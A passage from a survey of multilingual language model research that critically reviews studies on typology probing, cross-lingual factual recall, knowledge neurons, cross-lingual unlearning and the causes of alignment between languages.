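Bjerva and Augenstein (2018), in *From Phonology to Syntax*, looked for such patterns in the same vectors. They first trained the vectors further on one of four tasks, then predicted each WALS feature by copying its value from the language with the most similar vector. They tested this on randomly chosen languages and on a family left out of the training data. The table compares the accuracy of the retrained vectors with that of always choosing the most common value.

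| Features, and task used for further training | Languages | Random split: commonest value (%) | Random split: vectors (%) | Unseen family: commonest value (%) | Unseen family: vectors (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sounds; converting spelling to pronunciation | 102 | 75.5 | 71.7 | 65.6 | 82.4 |
| Sounds; reproducing words | 824 | 59.4 | 53.1 | 63.7 | 77.5 |
| Word forms; inflecting words | 29 | 78.0 | 82.9 | 85.7 | 91.9 |
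| Word order; tagging parts of speech | 27 | 76.8 | 80.8 | 82.5 | 94.5 |

Bjerva and Augenstein took the results for unseen families as a sign that the vectors work even for languages about which nothing is known, but it's odd that features were easier to predict for an unseen family than for a random sample of languages. According to Östling and Kurfalı, the unseen family was the largest one available for each feature. Languages in one family often have the same value for a feature, so if the languages with the nearest vectors outside the family also have that value, nearly every prediction is right, and the score reflects something closer to one case than to dozens. Neighbouring languages from other families also stayed in the training data.

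Yu, He and Sagae (2021), in *Language Embeddings for Typology and Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, designed a task that depends more directly on word order. They replaced the words of 29 languages with English equivalents, shuffled each sentence, and trained a network to restore the original order. The German for "he has not seen the red dog" became "he has the red dog not seen", with each word marked as German. Because the words were English in every language, the network had to rely on the language's vector to place the verb.

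They then held out one language at a time and predicted its WALS features with a linear classifier. On the 26 languages they used to compare methods, vectors trained on Wikipedia scored 81% on 14 syntactic features, while always guessing the most common value scored 75%. On 20 features that shouldn't be predictable from word order, such as those about sounds, both scored 68%. This is some evidence that the classifier wasn't just recognising language families, since related languages tend to share sounds too. But the gain in syntax is small, and when Spanish was held out, the training data still included Portuguese, Catalan, Italian and French.

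### Probing ordinary sentences

Models such as mBERT have no separate vector for each language, so researchers have to look for typology in the representations of ordinary text. In *What does it mean to be language-agnostic?*, Choenni and Shutova (2020) used the 25 WALS features and seven pairs of related languages from their subtraction experiments. They labelled each of 10,000 sentences per language with that language's WALS value, then trained a small classifier to predict the value using one language from each pair, such as Hindi, and tested it on the other, such as Marathi.

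The table gives F1 scores averaged over the possible values of each feature. LASER is an encoder trained to translate. The baseline uses encoders with random weights, from which the classifier learned only to choose each feature's most common value.

| Feature | mBERT | LASER | Baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order of object and verb | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.46 |
| Prepositions or postpositions | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.46 |
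| Order of adjective and noun | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| Definite articles | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| Verbs that change their root, like "go" and "went" | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Order of subject and verb | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.36 |

The perfect scores are less impressive than they look because only one of the seven test languages, Marathi, puts the object before the verb. Always answering "object after verb" gives an F1 of 0.92 for that value and 0 for the other, which averages to the baseline of 0.46. A classifier can score 1.00 just by detecting that Marathi is more like Hindi than like Russian or Italian. Prepositions divide the test languages in the same way, so the first two rows are effectively one result. The experiment has 70,000 training sentences but only seven training languages, all Indo-European.

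Choenni and Shutova argue that the classifier did more than recognise related languages, because it sometimes predicted a feature correctly when the paired language had a different value for it. Their two examples are Spanish and French. But the training data included both Portuguese and Italian, so the classifier may have copied the value from whichever of them was not the paired language.

Choenni and Shutova also compared layers and found that the scores stayed high throughout mBERT and XLM-R but fell in the higher layers of LASER and XLM, the two models trained on translations. In those layers, the representations of sentences from different languages also mixed together. They concluded that a model loses typological information as it becomes more universal. But the scores would also fall if the higher layers lost only the information that identifies a language or its family.

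### Relatives and neighbours

Suppose a sample has four families of five languages each. Two families put the object before the verb, two put it after, and a model's vectors encode only a language's family. If researchers hold out one language at a time, each test language has four relatives in the training data, so a classifier can predict word order with 100% accuracy. If they hold out a whole family, the classifier has no basis for predicting its word order because the training data contains no languages from that family.

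Östling and Kurfalı demonstrated this with real languages. They built vectors purely from the similarity of basic vocabulary, which gave them no direct information about grammar. A classifier predicted the order of object and verb from these vectors far better when the training data could include relatives of the test language than under stricter rules. Scores for Östling and Tiedemann's letter-based vectors rose similarly, which suggests that those vectors also mainly encode similarity of vocabulary.

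Holding out the test language's family isn't enough, because neighbouring languages can borrow grammar from one another. Östling and Kurfalı therefore also excluded training languages that came from the same large region of the world as the test language or appeared in a list of its possible contacts. They drew only one training language from each family, because two large families that happened to have similar vectors and the same word order could otherwise make the classifier look successful. They repeated the sampling 401 times and compared the results with those for shuffled labels, which gave about 50% accuracy.

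They applied this test to 12 sets of vectors trained on translation, letter prediction and other tasks, including several from earlier studies. Most failed. The clear exception was a new model that predicted the next word instead of the next letter. Its input placed translations close together in a common space, so the language's vector mainly had to supply the word order, much as in Yu and colleagues' experiment.

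The next table gives this model's F1 scores, weighting every family equally. For comparison, Östling and Kurfalı also estimated word order directly, by transferring grammatical annotations between aligned Bible translations and finding which order was more common.

| Order of | Vectors from next-word prediction | Direct counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Object and verb | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Preposition or postposition and noun | 0.87 | 0.98 |
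| Numeral and noun | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Subject and verb | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Relative clause and noun | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Adjective and noun | 0.64 | 0.85 |

A neural network can therefore learn some typological features without being trained to identify them. But the direct counts show that the Bible text also contained good evidence about adjectives and relative clauses, which a linear classifier could not recover from the network's vectors.

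Even under these rules, a classifier may score well by detecting a different feature. Two of the other models were trained without sentences, only to turn one form of a word into another, such as "annotate" into "annotating". Their vectors still predicted the order of object and verb with an F1 of around 0.7. Östling and Kurfalı found that these predictions more closely matched whether a language mainly uses prefixes or suffixes. Similarly, a classifier they trained on the order of relative clauses predicted whether a language uses prepositions or postpositions much better (0.88) than it predicted the order of relative clauses (0.65).

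Some of the remaining errors come from the labels. For five languages, the classifier and the direct counts agreed on the order of object and verb but disagreed with URIEL. Östling and Kurfalı checked grammars or counts for three of them, including Yine, an Arawakan language whose database entry lists it as object-first. All three had flexible order, so a single label was questionable.

### Predicting features without any text

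Correlations between features are strong enough to fill many of the gaps in WALS without a language model. The *SIGTYP 2020 Shared Task* (2020) was a competition to fill such gaps for 149 languages. Its organisers held out six groups of related languages on different continents, and removed from the training data all other languages within 1,000 km of them. The rest of the test languages were a random sample.

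Vastl and colleagues won with a system that used only the database. To predict a missing feature t from a known feature s, part of their system scores each possible value y by

$$P(t=y\mid s=x)\,\times\,\log c(s=x,\,t=y)\,\times\,I(s,t),$$

where x is the known value and c is the number of training languages with both values. A coincidence that occurs in just one language scores zero, because log 1 = 0. The last factor, mutual information, measures how much s reveals about t in general. The system tries every known feature, as well as the language's family and location, and uses the one with the highest score. For example, of 54 training languages that put the verb first, then the subject, then the object, 28 put the adjective after the noun and 19 put it before.

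Vastl and colleagues combined this method with a small neural network and predicted 70.7% of the missing values correctly, compared with 51.4% for always choosing the most common value. The formula alone did slightly better, at 71.1%. The organisers report 75% for the combined system because they averaged the scores within each group of languages first. They also tried copying values from the language with the most similar vector, using Östling and Tiedemann's vectors. This did significantly better than choosing the most common value in only one of the six held-out groups, which supports Östling and Kurfalı's doubts about those vectors.

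A typological probe doesn't necessarily have to beat 70.7%, because the winning system was given some of each test language's features, about half of them overall, and a probe is given none. But the competition shows that successes on 25 features are far from independent. If a model encoded only the order of object and verb, a probe could still predict several other features fairly well.

### Asking a large language model

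Researchers can also ask a model about a language's grammar directly. Arčon and colleagues turned WALS into multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o, released in 2024, was the most accurate model they tested, at 36.7%. Every model beat random guessing, but none did better than always choosing the most common answer.

Arčon and colleagues suggest that the models capture broad patterns across languages but lack finer distinctions. That seems too favorable, since always choosing the most common answer worldwide would have beaten every model. Accuracy was highest for questions about vocabulary and among the lowest for questions about sounds. The size of a language's Wikipedia and the availability of other text predicted accuracy better than the language's family or location did. More text could help a model learn the grammar itself, but well-documented languages also have more written descriptions that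 a model could reproduce.

*LLM Agents as Computational Typologists* (2026) gave models the evidence that a linguist would use. Nearly all the models improved substantially with access to a reference grammar. Sentences with word-by-word translations helped less, and adding them to the grammar brought no significant gain. Even with this evidence, models scored higher in areas of grammar where always guessing the most common value would also score higher. The study suggests that the models still relied partly on background knowledge, although areas in which most languages have the same value are also easier.

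These tests measure what a model can state about languages, which may differ from what it encodes. A model could write Turkish with the verb in the right place and still describe the rule wrongly, or correctly describe a language that it can't write. To compare the two, researchers would have to question and probe the same model on the same languages. Verma and colleagues used a method that could serve for the probing. They averaged the activation of each unit in Llama-3.2-1B over text in a language, then tried to predict URIEL features from one unit at a time. This gives only one data point per language, while the model has thousands of units, so some would fit a feature by chance. Others might fit because they respond to a script that several similar languages share. Languages that differ from their relatives and neighbours would make the most useful test cases, because neither shared script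 nor family resemblance would give the right answer.

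## Are facts shared across languages?

Researchers also test models' factual knowledge with cloze probing. They give a model a sentence with a gap, such as "Paris is the capital of ___", and check which word the model gives the highest probability. This requires no trained classifier, so it tests what the model can produce rather than everything its representations contain. If a model answers correctly in English but not in Hungarian, it may have stored the fact in a form that only English prompts can retrieve. It may also have failed because the Hungarian prompt was badly worded or the Hungarian answer was harder to produce.

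### The same facts in 53 languages

LAMA, an English benchmark from 2019, stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, with one handwritten template per relation, such as "X is the capital of Y". In *Multilingual LAMA*, Kassner, Dufter and Schütze (2021) extended it to 53 languages as mLAMA. They translated the templates with Google Translate and took the names of people and places from Wikidata and Google's Knowledge Graph. Many names had no translation, so the average language has only 43% of the 37,498 English facts. To compare languages fairly, they divided mBERT's accuracy in each language by its English accuracy on the same facts.

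The original LAMA lets the model choose any word, which causes errors unrelated to knowledge. Asked where someone was born, mBERT tended to answer with a year, since "was born in 1950" is also good English. Kassner and colleagues therefore ranked only the objects that occur with the relation, in this case cities. For a name e that the tokenizer splits into l pieces, they put l gaps in the template t and averaged the log probabilities of the pieces:

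$$\mathrm{score}(e)=\frac{1}{l}\sum_{i=1}^{l}\log p(m_i=e_i\mid t_l).$$

For answers of several pieces, this raised average accuracy from 3% to 17%.

Accuracy still ranged from about 20% to almost 100% of the English level, and in 32 languages it was below 60% of that level. The answers also depended on the language of the question. The next table lists mBERT's most frequent answers to "X was created in ___" for the same facts in four languages, with the count for each answer.

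| Language of the question | Most frequent answer | Second most frequent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | Japan (170) | Italy (56) |
| German | Germany (217) | Japan (70) |
| Italian | Italy (167) | Japan (92) |
| Dutch | Netherlands (172) | Italy (50) |

Kassner and colleagues concluded that mBERT doesn't store knowledge about entities independently of language. Its bias toward answering "Italy" when queried in Italian is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Italian texts presumably mention Italy more often than English ones do, so a model with a single store of facts could still default to "Italy" in Italian whenever it lacked the relevant fact.

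Taking the answer that the model gave in most languages raised accuracy to 41.1%, from 35.0% for English questions alone. That could mean the model stores different facts for different languages, but voting would also help if the model used the same stored facts for every language and made different mistakes in each.

### Answers of several tokens

In *X-FACTR*, Jiang, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020) tested models in 23 languages without giving them a list of candidate answers. More than three quarters of the facts involve names of several tokens, so the model also had to predict the length of the answer. They tried every length from one gap up to five or ten and kept the model's most confident answer. Filling all the gaps at once can produce nonsense such as "United of president". Filling the gap with the most confident prediction first, then using it to predict the others, worked better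 in languages with little text but worse in those with plenty.

Accuracy was below 15% even in English and Spanish, and below 5% in some languages, such as Marathi and Yoruba. The models recalled almost half of the facts in only one language. This doesn't show that they stored those facts separately for each language, because a model that fails so often could store a fact once and still produce it in only one language.

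Answer length explains some of the differences in accuracy between languages. Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models*, found that mBERT answered 16.9% of mLAMA questions correctly in Italian and 1.3% in Japanese, even when given the right number of mask tokens. On single-token answers, it scored 15.3% in both languages. Only 126 Japanese answers were that short, compared with 1,675 Italian ones, so the two sets of facts differ. But across languages, accuracy tended to fall as the average number of tokens per answer rose, with a correlation of −0.81.

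### When the question is ungrammatical

A fixed template can also produce bad grammar. The mathematician Sofya Kovalevskaya was born in Moscow. The Russian template for "X was born in Y" uses the masculine verb, and mLAMA fills both slots with dictionary forms:

- Template: Софья Ковалевская **родился** в **Москва**
- Correct Russian: Софья Ковалевская **родилась** в **Москве**

The verb has the wrong gender and the city has the wrong case. A model that encodes the fact may still give "Москва" a low probability, because Russian requires "Москве" here. Ranking only cities doesn't fully solve this. "Осло" (Oslo) has the same form in every case, so it would fit the sentence's grammar better than "Москва" even if the model had learned no association between Kovalevskaya and Norway.

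X-FACTR avoids such errors by marking the required gender and case in each template and inflecting the words automatically. Native speakers judged 88% of its prompts natural and correct on average. But when Kassner and colleagues compared X-FACTR's templates with their own machine-translated ones on 14 languages, mBERT scored 23% with X-FACTR's and 24% with theirs, so correct grammar seemed to make little difference.

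Semenov and Sennrich (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks*, revisited the question with a decoder, Llama-2-7B. They compared mLAMA's templates with whole sentences translated by Google Translate. For four Slavic languages, they also had GPT-4o-mini translate the sentences using the names from Wikidata. The table gives the percentage of facts for which the model ranked the right answer above every alternative (up to 50 per fact). The facts differ between languages, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

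| Language | mLAMA template | Google Translate | GPT-4o-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Czech | 57.9 | 67.0 | 61.5 |
| Russian | 51.2 | 58.6 | 54.5 |
| Ukrainian | 48.8 | 52.5 | 49.2 |
| Croatian | 70.7 | 70.4 | 65.3 |
| Indonesian | 54.7 | 78.6 | – |
| Vietnamese | 58.7 | 76.5 | – |
| Danish | 56.8 | 64.0 | – |
| Chinese | 2.0 | 5.9 | – |
| Spanish | 72.5 | 72.5 | – |

Google's sentences raised accuracy by an average of 8 points, but better grammar doesn't seem to be the main reason. The largest gains were in Indonesian and Vietnamese, which have little inflection, and came mostly from better wording. In Czech, the template about capital cities used "kapitál", which means financial capital. With the right term, accuracy at naming a country's capital rose from 52% to 89%. Google Translate also added helpful details, such as what kind of thing a name refers to. GPT-4o-mini had to keep the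 given names and a uniform wording, so its sentences come closer to isolating the effect of grammar. They raised the Slavic scores by an average of only 0.5 points.

The table leaves out one effect of grammar. Semenov and Sennrich accepted the right answer in either its dictionary or inflected form, whereas mLAMA accepts only the dictionary form. Even with the Russian templates, the inflected form ranked 5.8 places higher on average than the dictionary form, so mLAMA's scoring would have marked some correct answers wrong.

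### Consistency and accuracy

A model can also give the same answer in different languages and still be wrong. *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Fernández and Bisazza, 2023) therefore measures consistency separately from accuracy. Suppose we ask four models for the capitals of Canada and Australia, once in English and once in Greek.

| English answers | Greek answers | Accuracy in each language | Same answer |
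| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ottawa, Canberra | Ottawa, Canberra | 100% | 100% |
| Toronto, Sydney | Toronto, Sydney | 0% | 100% |
| Ottawa, Sydney | Toronto, Canberra | 50% | 0% |
| Toronto, Sydney | Montreal, Melbourne | 0% | 0% |

The second model is wrong every time, but its mistakes suggest that it uses the same information in both languages. The third is right half the time in each language, but never about the same country in both. An older measure, which Jiang and colleagues used, counts only correct answers, so it would miss the agreement between languages in the second row.

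Qi and colleagues proposed a score called RankC, which compares how the model ranks all N candidate answers in the two languages:

$$\mathrm{RankC}=\sum_{j=1}^{N}w_j\,P@j,\qquad w_j=\frac{e^{N-j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{N-k}}.$$

Here P@j is the proportion of the top j candidates that the two languages share, and the final score is the average over all questions. With ten candidates, the first three terms have weights of about 63%, 23% and 9%. If Ottawa is first and Toronto second in the English ranking, and the Greek ranking differs only in swapping them, RankC drops from 100% to 37%.

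*Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (2026) describes RankC as independent of accuracy, and *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) also uses the metric. That independence is limited, because a model that answers 80% of questions correctly in both languages must give the same first answer to at least 60% of them.

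Qi and colleagues kept only the questions from existing benchmarks that were available in every language, which left 6,792 questions in 17 languages. The decoder BLOOM-3B had an average RankC of only 25%. Two random rankings of ten candidates would score about 16%, and for some questions agreement is easier. The candidates for "Steve Jobs worked for ___" include Germany and Berlin as well as Apple, so the rankings in two languages could agree more than chance would predict just because both place companies first.

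Consistency was highest among languages in the Latin script, including Vietnamese and Turkish, and between Russian and Ukrainian. Shared spellings of names may explain part of this. Accuracy rose from 21% to 26% between the smallest BLOOM model and one five times larger, but RankC rose by only about 2 points. All these models are small by current standards, so we can infer little from this result about whether much larger models are more consistent.

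### Is a fact stored once?

Even perfect consistency across languages wouldn't prove that a model stores a fact once, because it could have learned the fact separately from French and Dutch text. Similar representations wouldn't prove it either, because separately trained monolingual models can use each other's vectors for a country once a rotation aligns them.

Zhao and colleagues distinguish three possibilities. A fact is independent if the model represents it with different neurons in different languages. It is shared if the model learned it from text in several languages but represents it with similar neurons. It is transferred if the model can recall it in a language whose training text never contained it.

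To separate facts represented independently in each language from the others, one study looked for the 50 neurons in mBERT whose values for a fact differed most from their average for other facts with the same relation. For the question of where William Pitt the Younger worked, the active neurons were similar in English and German, and similar in Indonesian and Malay, but differed between the two pairs. Across the 30 languages with the best scores, the average Jaccard similarity was 0.24, which corresponds to about 19 of the 50 neurons in common. This overlap needs to be compared with the overlap between different facts, because two questions with the same answer, such as "Google", could share neurons that respond to the name.

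To find transferred facts, the researchers searched each language's Wikipedia for passages that contained both the subject and the object. mBERT correctly predicted many facts that had no such passage, but most were easy to guess. It could copy the owner of "Sega Sports R&D" from the name, or infer from the name Go Hyeon-jeong that the person's native language is Korean. Some were hard to guess, such as the fact that NBC first aired "Crime & Punishment". These hard-to-guess facts appeared particularly in Albanian, Slovenian and Galician.

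Even these facts may not all have been transferred. The search matched exact strings, and Albanian and Slovenian inflect names, so it could have missed passages that stated a fact but used a different ending for a name. The evidence therefore supports some transfer in mBERT, but probably less than the number of missing facts suggests.

### Knowledge neurons across languages

Finding neurons that are active for a fact doesn't show that the model needs them. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *One Mind, Many Tongues*, searched for language-agnostic knowledge neurons, which should contribute to the right answer in every language. They wrote several versions of each question for 7,849 facts in seven languages. For each neuron, they estimated how much the probability p of the right answer depends on its value, using integrated gradients:

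$$\mathrm{Attr}=(w-w')\int_0^1\frac{\partial p\big(w'+\alpha(w-w')\big)}{\partial w}\,d\alpha.$$

Here w is the neuron's actual value and w′ is its baseline value, taken from the same question with one token replaced by an uninformative one. The integral adds up the effect on p as the neuron's value moves from w′ to w.

They then favoured neurons with a high average score and little variation, first across rewordings and then across languages. Subtracting the standard deviation from the average would leave a neuron that scored 0.8 in each of three languages at 0.8. A neuron that scored 1.0, 1.0 and 0.4 has the same average but would drop to about 0.52.

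Setting the weights of the selected neurons to zero should erase a fact in all seven languages. The table shows the results for Llama 3, averaged over the languages. AMIG is an earlier method that finds neurons for each language separately and keeps only those common to all the languages.

| Neurons removed | Erasure score on the original questions | Erasure score on rewordings | Unrelated answers left unchanged (%) |
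| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 40.9 | 35.8 | 7.1 |
| AMIG | 50.3 | 44.5 | 9.2 |
| Cao and colleagues' method | 68.2 | 61.5 | 10.1 |

The last column undermines the claim that these neurons store particular facts. The edit changed the model's answers to about 90% of unrelated questions, and removing random neurons did similar damage. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the large number of neurons they had to edit. Their method evidently finds neurons that matter more than random ones in several languages, but an edit that disrupts so many answers can't show where a single fact is stored.

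### Where the answers diverge

Other experiments compare languages on facts that a model gets right in one and wrong in another. *Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) introduces KLAR for this purpose, a dataset of 2,619 facts about 20 relations in 17 languages. It suits decoders because every prompt ends where the answer should begin, as in "What is the capital of Canada? The answer is:". It excludes relations with several correct answers. The researchers checked the whole answer because the Chinese words for Antarctica and South America begin with the same character, and BLOOM-560M gave one when the other was correct.

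The logit lens applies a model's final output step to an earlier layer's representation to see which words the model would predict from there. In a logit lens analysis of Llama-2-7B, the correct answer began to rise in the rankings around layer 12 of 32, in both English and the language of the question. Around layer 28, the English word started to fall, while the word in the question's language kept rising.

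When the model was right in English but wrong in another language, the correct answer usually rose in rank in the middle layers too, but a wrong answer overtook it near the end. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model retrieves the fact in a shared form and then makes a mistake when converting it into the output language. These rankings are averages, so there may be questions for which the correct answer never rose.

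To fix this, they replaced the last layers with one linear map per language, fitted on questions that the model had answered correctly. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% in Llama-2-7B and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM-560M. The maps removed only about one error in six or seven. In Llama 2 they started from layer 30, so they couldn't undo mistakes from the two layers before them. Better conversion clearly helps, but most of the errors remain unexplained.

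The study of knowledge neurons found a high proportion of its language-agnostic neurons in the last few layers, which also conflicts somewhat with Wang and colleagues' finding that the languages separate there. Neurons close to the output can affect an answer's probability directly, so the attribution method may favour them even if the model retrieved the fact much earlier.

### Does deleting a fact in one language delete it in others?

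If a model stored a fact only once, deleting it in English should also remove it in Spanish. In *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) tested this by translating TOFU, a set of English questions about fictional authors, into Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese. They applied several unlearning methods, which are designed to remove chosen facts from a trained model without harming its other abilities.

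TOFU measures forgetting with a p-value from a test that compares the unlearned model with one that never learned the facts. Lizzo and Heck describe the test as comparing the model before and after unlearning, but then a high p-value would mean that nothing had changed. Their numbers make sense only under TOFU's definition. A p-value above 0.1 counts as success, although it shows only that the test didn't detect a difference. Utility combines nine measures of the model's remaining abilities. The table gives results for Llama 3 after unlearning in English.

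| Method | p-value in English | p-value in Spanish | Utility in English | Utility in Spanish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gradient ascent | 1 × 10⁻²³ | 8 × 10⁻²² | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NPO | 0.03 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| FLAT | 0.08 | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| UNLEARN | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

Gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the facts less probable, failed even in English, so its failure in Spanish is not evidence about how the model stores facts. FLAT's results are more informative because it came close to success in English but had almost no effect on the facts in Spanish, though it did reduce the model's general ability in Spanish. Suppressing an answer in one language can evidently leave the fact available in another.

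Only UNLEARN, an earlier method by the same researchers, succeeded in both languages. It finds and removes the directions in the model's weights that are most responsible for the facts. In Llama 3, deletion in English also carried over to Italian. It fell short for Hindi written in Devanagari (p = 0.04) but succeeded for Hindi written in Latin letters (p = 0.17). Aya-23 showed the same pattern for Chinese characters and their romanised form. The difference between 0.04 and 0.17 is small compared with FLAT's failure, so the deletion probably had some effect on the Devanagari questions too.

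Lizzo and Heck then separated the directions into a part common to all the languages and a remainder for each one. Removing the common part made the model forget the facts in every language, while removing one language's remainder made it forget them mainly in that language. They take this as causal evidence for an interlingua, but the second result shows that the common part isn't enough. To answer in Spanish, for example, the model also needs something specific to Spanish, which could be a partial copy of the fact or a route from the shared fact to a Spanish answer.

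## Why do languages align without translated training data?

Researchers have proposed several reasons why mBERT's languages aligned even though nothing in its training marked which sentences were translations. The languages share some words, such as "DNA" and "Paris", and the same layers process all of them. A model with limited capacity may save space by using one representation for several languages. Languages also resemble one another in structure, and texts in different languages describe the same world. Finally, the training text may happen to contain translations.

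### Shared words and shared layers

Pires and colleagues suspected that word pieces found in every language, such as numbers and web addresses, cause the languages to align. Each of these pieces has a single vector, so training would draw the words that appear near it in each language's text into the same region, then the words that appear near those.

Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019), in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, tested this with eight-layer encoders trained on English plus French, Russian or Chinese. To remove shared words, they added a language label to every word, so the English "Paris" and the French "Paris" became separate vocabulary entries. To remove shared layers, they gave each language its own copy of the lower layers. They then fine-tuned each model on English and tested it on the other language. The table gives the average score change,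 in points, compared with an ordinary bilingual model.

| Change to the model or its training text | XNLI | Named entities | Parsing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web pages instead of Wikipedia for the second language | −1.4 | −6.2 | −2.5 |
| No shared words | −1.1 | −2.4 | −0.9 |
| Separate word embeddings | −4.5 | −4.1 | −1.8 |
| Separate layers 1–3 | −3.4 | −5.3 | −2.8 |
| Separate layers 1–6 | −22.6 | −38.7 | −17.8 |
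| Separate embeddings and layers 1–6 | −29.6 | −47.1 | −33.3 |

Shared words evidently matter little. Even the 2.4-point loss on named entities seems to come from using a separate tokenizer for each language, because a model that had separate tokenizers but kept its shared words lost 3.3 points. Karthikeyan K and colleagues (2020) independently found that shared words play only a minor role. Adding shared words can still help distant languages. When Wu and colleagues randomly replaced some training words with dictionary translations, XNLI accuracy rose from 68.3% to 72.1% in Chinese but only from 73.6% to 74.0% in French.

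When the two languages had separate embeddings and separate first six layers, sharing only the top two, XNLI accuracy fell to 34.4% in Chinese, where guessing would give 33.3%, and to 51.6% in French. Wu and colleagues concluded that shared parameters are the key ingredient. They are right about transfer, but the experiment doesn't show that the two languages' representations stopped resembling each other. A classifier fine-tuned on English works on Chinese only if the representations of both languages enter the shared layers along the same directions. With separate lower layers, the Chinese representations might have the same layout as the English ones but a different orientation.

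The experiment with web pages is a weak test of whether the content needs to be similar, because web pages and Wikipedia mention many of the same people, places and events. Similarity between the languages seems to matter more. Separating only the embeddings lowered XNLI scores by 0.9 points in French and 7.5 in Chinese.

### Moving an English model to another language

In *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations*, Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama (2019) asked whether a model has to learn its languages at the same time. They trained an encoder on English alone, froze its layers, and learned new word embeddings for a second language by having the model fill in masked words in that language. They then fine-tuned the layers on an English task using the English embeddings, swapped in the second language's embeddings, and tested the model on that language.

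The table compares this method with joint training on two tasks. XQuAD tests whether the model can find, in a paragraph, the answer to a question. Both averages include English.

| Model | XNLI accuracy, 15 languages (%) | XQuAD F1, 11 languages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joint training on two languages, one vocabulary | 70.4 | 64.9 |
| Joint training on two languages, separate vocabularies | 71.1 | 67.0 |
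| English model with new word embeddings | 67.8 | 61.1 |
| The same, with the best additions for each task | 70.0 | 66.8 |
| English model built on mapped static embeddings | 60.1 | 39.5 |

Joint training worked slightly better with separate vocabularies, which also counts against shared words as the cause. Artetxe and colleagues suggest that the important factor is the number of vocabulary entries per language. With a common vocabulary, the two languages must share the same 32,000 entries.

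With some additions, the transferred English model came close to the jointly trained ones. On XNLI, the best version also learned new position embeddings, the vectors that encode where each token is in the sentence, and added random noise during fine-tuning. On XQuAD, the best version also needed adapters, which are small trainable modules between the frozen layers, so it learned more about the second language than its vocabulary.

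Transfer evidently doesn't require joint training, but this method still uses shared parameters. The second language passes through layers trained on English. For the model to predict a missing Greek word, training has to give Greek words vectors that those layers can process. This may also explain why the results in the last row of the table are so much worse. For that row, the researchers used a rotation to fix both languages' embeddings in advance, so the second language's embeddings could not adapt to the layers.

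Artetxe and colleagues also trained models on other languages and moved them to English. They concluded that knowledge of meaning transfers better than knowledge of syntax, but their results make this contrast less clear. On subject–verb agreement, the model that started from Bulgarian scored 58.4%, compared with 86.5% for a model trained on English. On deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the scores were 56.9% and 59.1%. Guessing gives 50% on both tasks, so the English model was already close to chance on the second, leaving little room for a drop. On another test of meaning, which compares a model's similarity scores for words with human ratings, the correlation fell from 0.459 to 0.289.

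### Models with nothing in common

If languages organise information similarly, models trained separately should also develop similar representations. Wu and colleagues found this in encoders each trained on one language. Similarity, measured by CKA, was only slightly lower between these models than between the two languages of a bilingual model, and the difference was smaller for more distant languages. They also used word pairs from 10,000 translated sentences to fit rotations that mapped another model's representations onto the English model's, then gave the results to a parser trained on the English representations. This worked fairly well for parsing but less well for recognising named entities.

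Zhou and colleagues extended the result to decoders. In models of the same design, CKA averaged 0.78 for translations and 0.17 for shuffled pairs. Because those models shared a design, the researchers also compared five models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters from different research groups. These had different tokenizers and training text and, in most cases, different architectures. CKA averaged 0.71 for translations and 0.18 for shuffled pairs.

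Alignment also increased as training text grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes per language, although the models trained on more text were larger. It was stronger between similar languages. CKA was 0.82 for English and German but 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic, and across 36 language pairs its rank correlation with syntactic distance was −0.64.

None of this alignment can come from shared layers or a shared vocabulary. Limited capacity can't explain it in the usual way either, because a monolingual model doesn't have to fit a second language into its parameters. The remaining explanation, which Zhou and colleagues argue for, is that the texts are similar in structure and content. Their experiments don't separate these two effects, which would require, for example, texts in two languages about entirely different subjects.

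The separate models still don't share directions, so their vectors need a rotation. Fitting the rotation took about 4,000 parallel sentences per language pair, so the method uses translated data after training instead of during it. Joint training can make the rotation unnecessary because the same layers process both languages, which is easier if both languages use the same directions.

Zhou and colleagues ran their patching experiment on five target languages, including German. Rotated English vectors made the matching capital more probable in 66% to 85% of cases, compared with 76% to 98% for vectors from the target model itself. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the first patched layer for each language by its results. With a fixed layer, the English-to-German figure was 80% instead of 85%.

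Their measure counts any rise in the capital's probability as a success, even if the original answer remains more probable. This is weaker than flipping the model's prediction, which is how they describe the patch's effect. The measure also needs a baseline for each type of fact. In a test with continents, random vectors succeeded only 5% of the time, so the rotated vectors' 53% is well above chance. For the composers of musical works, the rotated vectors' 79% is less convincing, because random vectors reached 64% and there were only 56 cases.

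*Do Monolingual Language Models Learn Cross-Lingual Universal Conceptual Representations?* (2026) tested the same family of models and reports that patching works without any learned map. This conflicts with Zhou and colleagues, who found that unrotated vectors did worse than random ones. Zhou and colleagues' result is easier to believe because unrotated vectors also failed to find translations.

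### Translations in the training text

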